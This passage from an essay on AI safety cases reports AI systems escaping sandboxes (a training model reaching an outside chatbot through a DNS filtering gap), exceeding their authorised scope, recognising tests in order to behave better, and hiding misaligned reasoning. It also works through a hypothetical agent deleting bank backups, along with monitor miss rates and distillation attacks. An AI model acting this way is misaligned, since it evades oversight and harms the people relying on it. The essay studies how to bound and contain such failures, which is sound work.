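The proof assumes that the gateway is the only route to the money. An old payment system with a shared password would make the proof irrelevant, much as a shared software service gave OpenAI's agents a way out of their sandboxes. The proof also assumes that the running program is the one the engineers verified and that the agent can't edit the register. Testers need to check these assumptions by trying to break them.

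The rule also permits payments that staff approved by mistake. If an employee relies on the agent's summary of a forged invoice, the payment will be authorised and fraudulent. If staff approve one forged invoice in 20, the safeguard's miss rate for fraud is 5%, despite the proof. The agent could then accept a forged invoice in one session in 500, compared with one in 10,000 before, and stay within the limit of 100 fraudulent payments a year. This is an improvement, but the 5% depends on how staff behave and has to be measured by testing them with planted invoices.

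Hardware can also break the rule, for example when a memory fault changes an account number after the check. Computers also round numbers that verifiers often treat as exact. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to a boundary that rounding could change the verdict. An administrator under pressure, possibly from the agent itself, can also switch off the gateway or add a false approval.

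### Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of modelling the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to what an AI system does in the world. In this design, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that others can check. The certificate may prove that a harm can't happen within the world model, or put an upper limit on its probability.

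They argue for proofs because testing is weak for rare and unfamiliar situations. A proof covers everything the world model allows, including cases nobody thought to test, and a regulator can check it without trusting the developer. They expect AI to take over much of the labour that has kept formal verification rare. The competition offers some support for this, since the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and Vibecheck received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track. But writing a verifier for a fixed mathematical problem is much easier than describing the world.

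This is the core of Dickson's (2024) objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs concern symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a prover to use. Even with the right rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about most important threats. For example, proving that a molecule is harmless would require a reliable account of how it acts in every human body.

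One reply is that the world model can leave many outcomes open, as long as what really happens falls within the range it allows. Engineers reason this way when they design a bridge for the heaviest plausible load without predicting which lorries will cross it. A developer can also restrict the system to a narrow task, check its observations against the world model while it runs, and switch to a simpler backup when the two disagree. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes changing the system's surroundings instead, using hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they obey the required rules.

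These replies work best where people have built the surroundings to follow simple rules. A cautious world model has the same problem as the intervals in the small network, because if it allows too many outcomes, it can't rule out the harmful ones. For the payments agent, the model mostly needs to cover a register and a gateway, and the bank could similarly prove that no command from the agent can delete a backup less than 30 days old. For the weapon entry, it would have to cover biology, laboratories and the intentions of whoever reads the answer. Nobody has produced a model like that which allows enough outcomes to be trusted while still ruling out enough to prove anything useful.

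## Deciding whether typical-case testing plus safeguards is enough

Except in a few simple systems such as the payments gateway, nobody can prove the limits that matter most, so a developer has to argue for them in a safety case, using tests and measurements as evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence definition quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) restricts a safety case to "a given application in a given environment", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A case for a chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model once it can delete files. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a developer may keep a model on its own servers or publish the weights. If the developer publishes them, a case that relies on its monitor fails, because anyone can run the model without the monitor.

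The invented developer wants to claim that its model will cause at most 0.01 catastrophes a year in 1 billion sessions. It tested typical cases closely and left the tail to three safeguards, so its case needs five premises:

1. The tests represent use.
2. The remaining failure rate is below a known bound.
3. The safeguards cover every path to the harm.
4. The developer measured the safeguards' joint miss rate on relevant cases.
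5. Intervention comes before the harm is irreversible.

The claim needs all five. A low failure rate can offset a high joint miss rate, because the two multiply, but nothing can offset a path that the safeguards don't cover.

Developers of models too weak to cause the harm can use a simpler argument, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an inability safety case. A control safety case instead relies on the measures around a capable model. Inability may be enough for a weapon entry if the model has little knowledge of biology, but not for the bank entry, because that harm requires no unusual ability.

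### The running example completed

The developer has run 1 million representative sessions without a catastrophic action, so its 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. In a billion sessions, the safeguards might therefore have to stop as many as 3,000 catastrophic actions.

| Joint miss rate | Upper bound on catastrophes a year | Limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.003 | Met |
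| 1 in 300,000 | 0.01 | Just met |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | Missed 300-fold |

The top and bottom rows can describe the same three safeguards. If each misses one action in 100, all three together miss one in a million when their failures are independent, and about one in 1,000 when 10% of the failures share a cause. The safeguards stay within the limit only if no more than about one failure in 4,300 shares a cause. The release decision therefore depends almost entirely on the fraction of failures that share a cause, which the developer is unlikely to be able to measure.

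Three catastrophes a year is the upper bound from this evidence. The true failure rate may be far lower, but a million sessions are too few to show that. With a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 million, which takes about 300 million clean sessions. At ten minutes a session, 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel would take about seven months to complete them.

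These figures treat the joint miss rate as known. If the developer infers it from k independent harmful cases without a miss, the bound on the miss rate is 3/k. Multiplying this by 3/n, the bound from n clean sessions, gives 9/(nk). This product can be at most 10⁻¹¹, so a developer with a million clean sessions would also need 900,000 harmful cases without a miss.

That is stricter than necessary, because both tests would have to be lucky at once. With failure rate p and miss rate m, the chance that both come out clean is about e^(−(np + km)). For a given product c = p × m, this chance is at most e^(−2√(nkc)). Setting it to 5% gives

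c ≈ 2.25/(nk)

The developer would then need 225,000 harmful cases, still more than 30 times the number of red-team exchanges Anthropic used to test its newer misuse classifiers.

### Whether the tests represent use

The best evidence that testing predicts a model's ordinary behaviour comes from replaying recent traffic and later finding that the forecast rates match those in real use. This premise fails if users start a dangerous kind of session that the test could not have included, or if the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested.

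The effect of test recognition depends on which sessions it occurs in. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replayed coding tasks. If the invented developer discarded that share of its million sessions, the bound would rise only from 3 to 3.3 in a million. But if the model recognises as tests exactly those sessions that could lead it to do something catastrophic, the other 900,000 could not have revealed the failure.

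OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further training, according to The Indian Express. Developers can apply such thresholds only to the recognition they detect. In an audit on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic drew its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated. Anthropic considers this far from enough to rule out subtler awareness, and adds that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones".

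### Whether the failure rate is bounded

One catastrophic action in the million test sessions would raise the bound to 4.7 in a million, and four would raise it to about 9.2 in a million. With a joint miss rate of 1 in a million, the developer would meet its limit even after four catastrophic actions.

Few safety reviewers would agree to release an agent that had tried to destroy a bank's records four times in testing, and they would be right to refuse, even though this arithmetic allows it. An agent that tries to clear backups in testing may also find ways around the monitor. The four failures therefore cast doubt on the joint miss rate too, and reviewers should examine each one before counting it.

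The bound also fails if the grader misses planted failures, if the million sessions are variants of a few thousand situations, or if the developer tested several versions and picked the one with the fewest observed failures.

### Whether the safeguards cover every path

This premise has to hold almost without exception. Even with a joint miss rate of 1 in a million, the developer would exceed its limit if more than about one catastrophic action in 430,000 took a path with no safeguard on it. Sampling sessions is unlikely to reveal a path that rare, so testers have to look for gaps directly. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them and every service a model could access in training.

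Someone who copies the model can avoid all of the developer's safeguards. In adversarial distillation, they train a second model on the first model's answers and reasoning, then run the copy without filters or monitors. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attacks that tried to recover the model's hidden reasoning from an earlier answer. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This is a large improvement, but 0.2% is one attempt in 500, and an attacker can make thousands. An attacker can also learn a good deal from ordinary answers without recovering any hidden reasoning.

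### Whether the joint miss rate comes from relevant cases

Before release, the strongest evidence comes from running the same planted cases through every safeguard. The cases have to match the hazard. For example, how well a filter stops people seeking weapons is little evidence of how well a monitor will catch an agent that has confused two databases.

After release, a handful of real cases can show that the developer was wrong to assume that its safeguards fail independently. If each safeguard independently misses 1% of catastrophic actions, only one in 10,000 gets past the first two, and the chance of this happening even once in the first ten is about 0.1%. If it does happen, the developer should immediately abandon the estimate that only 1 in a million gets past all three, even though the third safeguard stopped the action.

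### Whether intervention comes in time

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical network addresses. Monitoring soon flagged the breach and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run "did not stop automatically as expected". Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and they shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

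A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. If the limit applied to this run, staff did not follow it. The September guidelines add an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The pause would not have helped here because somebody had acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI has since built the central system behind its 35-second stop for research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with the system before producing more output. Once someone stops the job, the check fails and output stops. Output also stops if the system goes down, as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model that monitors training can also trigger a stop. 日本時事新聞's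 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, the new system accounts for about 1% of the total time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job may keep running after the stop order, even without further output from the model, so a deletion script that the agent had already started could finish. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent performance results and no count of stops caused by false alarms.

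If the harm is complete before the stop in even one drill, this premise is false. For the bank entry, recovery depends on the read-only backups, not on any alarm.

### How developers argue their own cases

OpenAI calls for a safety case, a structured set of safety documents, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. According to IT之家, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. The managers who run the training are also held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident response. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

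In its 18 November account, OpenAI extends the argument to later stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Once employees are using the model, they may give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. Internal use involves fewer sessions than public release, but this access can make each one more dangerous.

OpenAI gives numbers mainly for how quickly it can intervene and, from the replayed coding tasks, for how well its tests represent actual use. It relies on judgement for the other premises. It lists layers of protection and attacks them to find gaps, but its guidelines set no maximum rate of catastrophic behaviour and no joint miss rate for the layers. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines call for monitoring with high recall, meaning a low miss rate, but give no figure.

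Anthropic argues more explicitly from prior evidence. The sabotage section of its February *Risk Report* (2026) first sets out what to expect of the models before testing them, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. It then describes an alignment assessment, which found no dangerous, coherent goals but some misalignment in particular contexts. The expectations serve as a Bayesian prior and the assessment as the test. This can be a reasonable way to argue that the failure rate is low, but it depends on judgement and doesn't produce a rate per session that the developer could put into a risk budget.

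In its outside review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the company overall but questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which gave it the impression that similar behaviours might remain undetected. METR recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that hides misaligned intentions. The missed behaviours were not severe, so they don't refute Anthropic's conclusion, but they make a clean assessment weaker evidence, much as missing a planted failure lowers confidence in a search.

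*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm from misuse above a stated threshold. It breaks that argument into smaller claims that a developer can test. Red-teamers can estimate how much effort an attack takes, but the number of attackers and their persistence remain matters of judgement.

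In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer has one month to notice a rising risk and respond before it crosses the threshold. They call the month arbitrary; it stands for a developer's conservative estimate of the time it needs. A month may be suitable when an attacker needs a long time to build a weapon, but a developer should base its own figure on drills, since OpenAI needed two and a half hours for a stop it had expected to be automatic.

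### Who checks the argument

In all these examples the developer writes the case, selects most of the evidence and makes the decision. Its managers may have vetoes, but they also know what the company loses by delaying. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company paused without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

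Critics doubt that a company in this position can judge itself fairly. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without the number of sessions. Still, anyone who presents a safety case after 80 incidents has to explain why each one does not undermine the case's premises.

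Publishing more helps only up to a point. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's August Risk Report moderately reassuring and credited the company with disclosing some alarming facts when it didn't have to. But he said his view assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check that assumption from the report itself.

Outside evaluators therefore want access to the company, not just its reports. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can receive access to training checkpoints, source code, data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall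 short of Altman's promise.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring subversion out
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If something is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

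*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR story, reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Von Arx says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

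Von Arx's objection is strong. The premise about timely intervention depends on how staff handle warnings, and an assessor who saw only test results and monitoring logs might have missed how staff handled the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

The first assessments also leave much of the hypothetical developer's problem unaddressed. They concentrate on training and internal use rather than a billion public sessions. According to ITPro, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in alignment tests. ITPro's descriptions don't mention measuring how often several safeguards miss the same action.

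In the longer term, OpenAI proposes a shared standard that would require every company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the ability to monitor models the main condition for passing the first one. A common rule would make caution less of a disadvantage. But the Greek outlet InfoCom, citing a TechCrunch report, notes that OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

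### Decisions that evidence changed

METR compared developers' policies and found that most set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are an example of such conditions in practice.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Using small runs to decide whether to start a large one is sensible, but they would miss a failure that appears only at the larger scale.

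After the DNS escape in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) ties the pause to that escape, while IT之家 links it to a wider pattern of agents gaining access to sensitive areas. The escape alone would have justified a pause, because that one case disproved the assumptions that the safeguards covered every path and that the stopping mechanism worked.

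OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the company dropped a planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on its own results. But a model that does not reliably stay in scope fails fairly often, and typical-case testing is good at finding frequent failures. The decision does not show that OpenAI would have caught a failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions.

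According to InfoCom, Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that can't support a billion sessions a year may be able to support fewer. With a failure rate of at most 3 in a million and a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the invented developer can allow 3.3 million sessions in the first year:

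3.3 million × 0.000003 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

If no failure occurs, those sessions count towards a lower bound for the next year. The table assumes that nothing changes and that the model never attempts a catastrophic action.

| Year | Clean sessions so far | Upper bound on failure rate | Sessions allowed that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 2 | 4.3 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 14 million |
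| 3 | 19 million | 1 in 6.3 million | 63 million |
| 4 | 81 million | 1 in 27 million | 270 million |
| 5 | 350 million | 1 in 120 million | 1.2 billion |

The developer would reach its intended billion sessions only in the fifth year. Few companies would keep one model unchanged for that long, so staged release also needs strong safeguards or good prior evidence. A model that failed on average once in a billion sessions would have about a 70% chance of reaching the fifth year without a failure.

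Safeguards make staging much less dangerous. If they jointly miss 1 in every 1,000 failures, the other 999 are near misses, in which the model begins something catastrophic and a safeguard stops it. The developer can learn from these and adjust. If it recorded one near miss by the end of the second year, the third year's allowance would fall from 63 million sessions to about 40 million.

The schedule works only if near misses reach the people who set the allowance. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI began a new process for reporting safety issues internally when it disclosed the six incidents in September. More reports could mean that the model is getting worse or that staff are getting better at noticing problems, and fewer could mean that staff have stopped bothering to report them. Planting a few incidents and counting how many staff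 report helps to tell these explanations apart. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that an agent can't erase the evidence.

The developer should write its stopping rules before each stage, while nobody yet has to defend a particular result. For the bank agent, they might be:

- If any deletion of live records gets past the monitor, the agent loses write access everywhere until the developer has explained the failure, even if the backups held.
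- If two catastrophic attempts of any kind occur in one stage, the number of sessions returns to the previous stage's level.
- If nobody can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, software ends the session without asking for permission.
- If the agent finishes a planted deletion during a drill, the next stage does not begin.

Each rule needs an owner who does not answer for the release date. Otherwise, someone under pressure can decide that this case is different.

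Every change requires some new tests, but not always the full set. A new tool adds situations that the old sample lacks and may allow failures that no safeguard covers. A retrained monitor needs a new joint test because it may now miss the same cases as another safeguard. A retrained model needs both a new count of clean sessions and a new joint test because it may fail in ways the safeguards were not tested on. Under OpenAI's guidelines, if a model turns out to be misaligned, its developer should be able to trace where it generated training data or graded other models' work, and the affected models may need retesting too.
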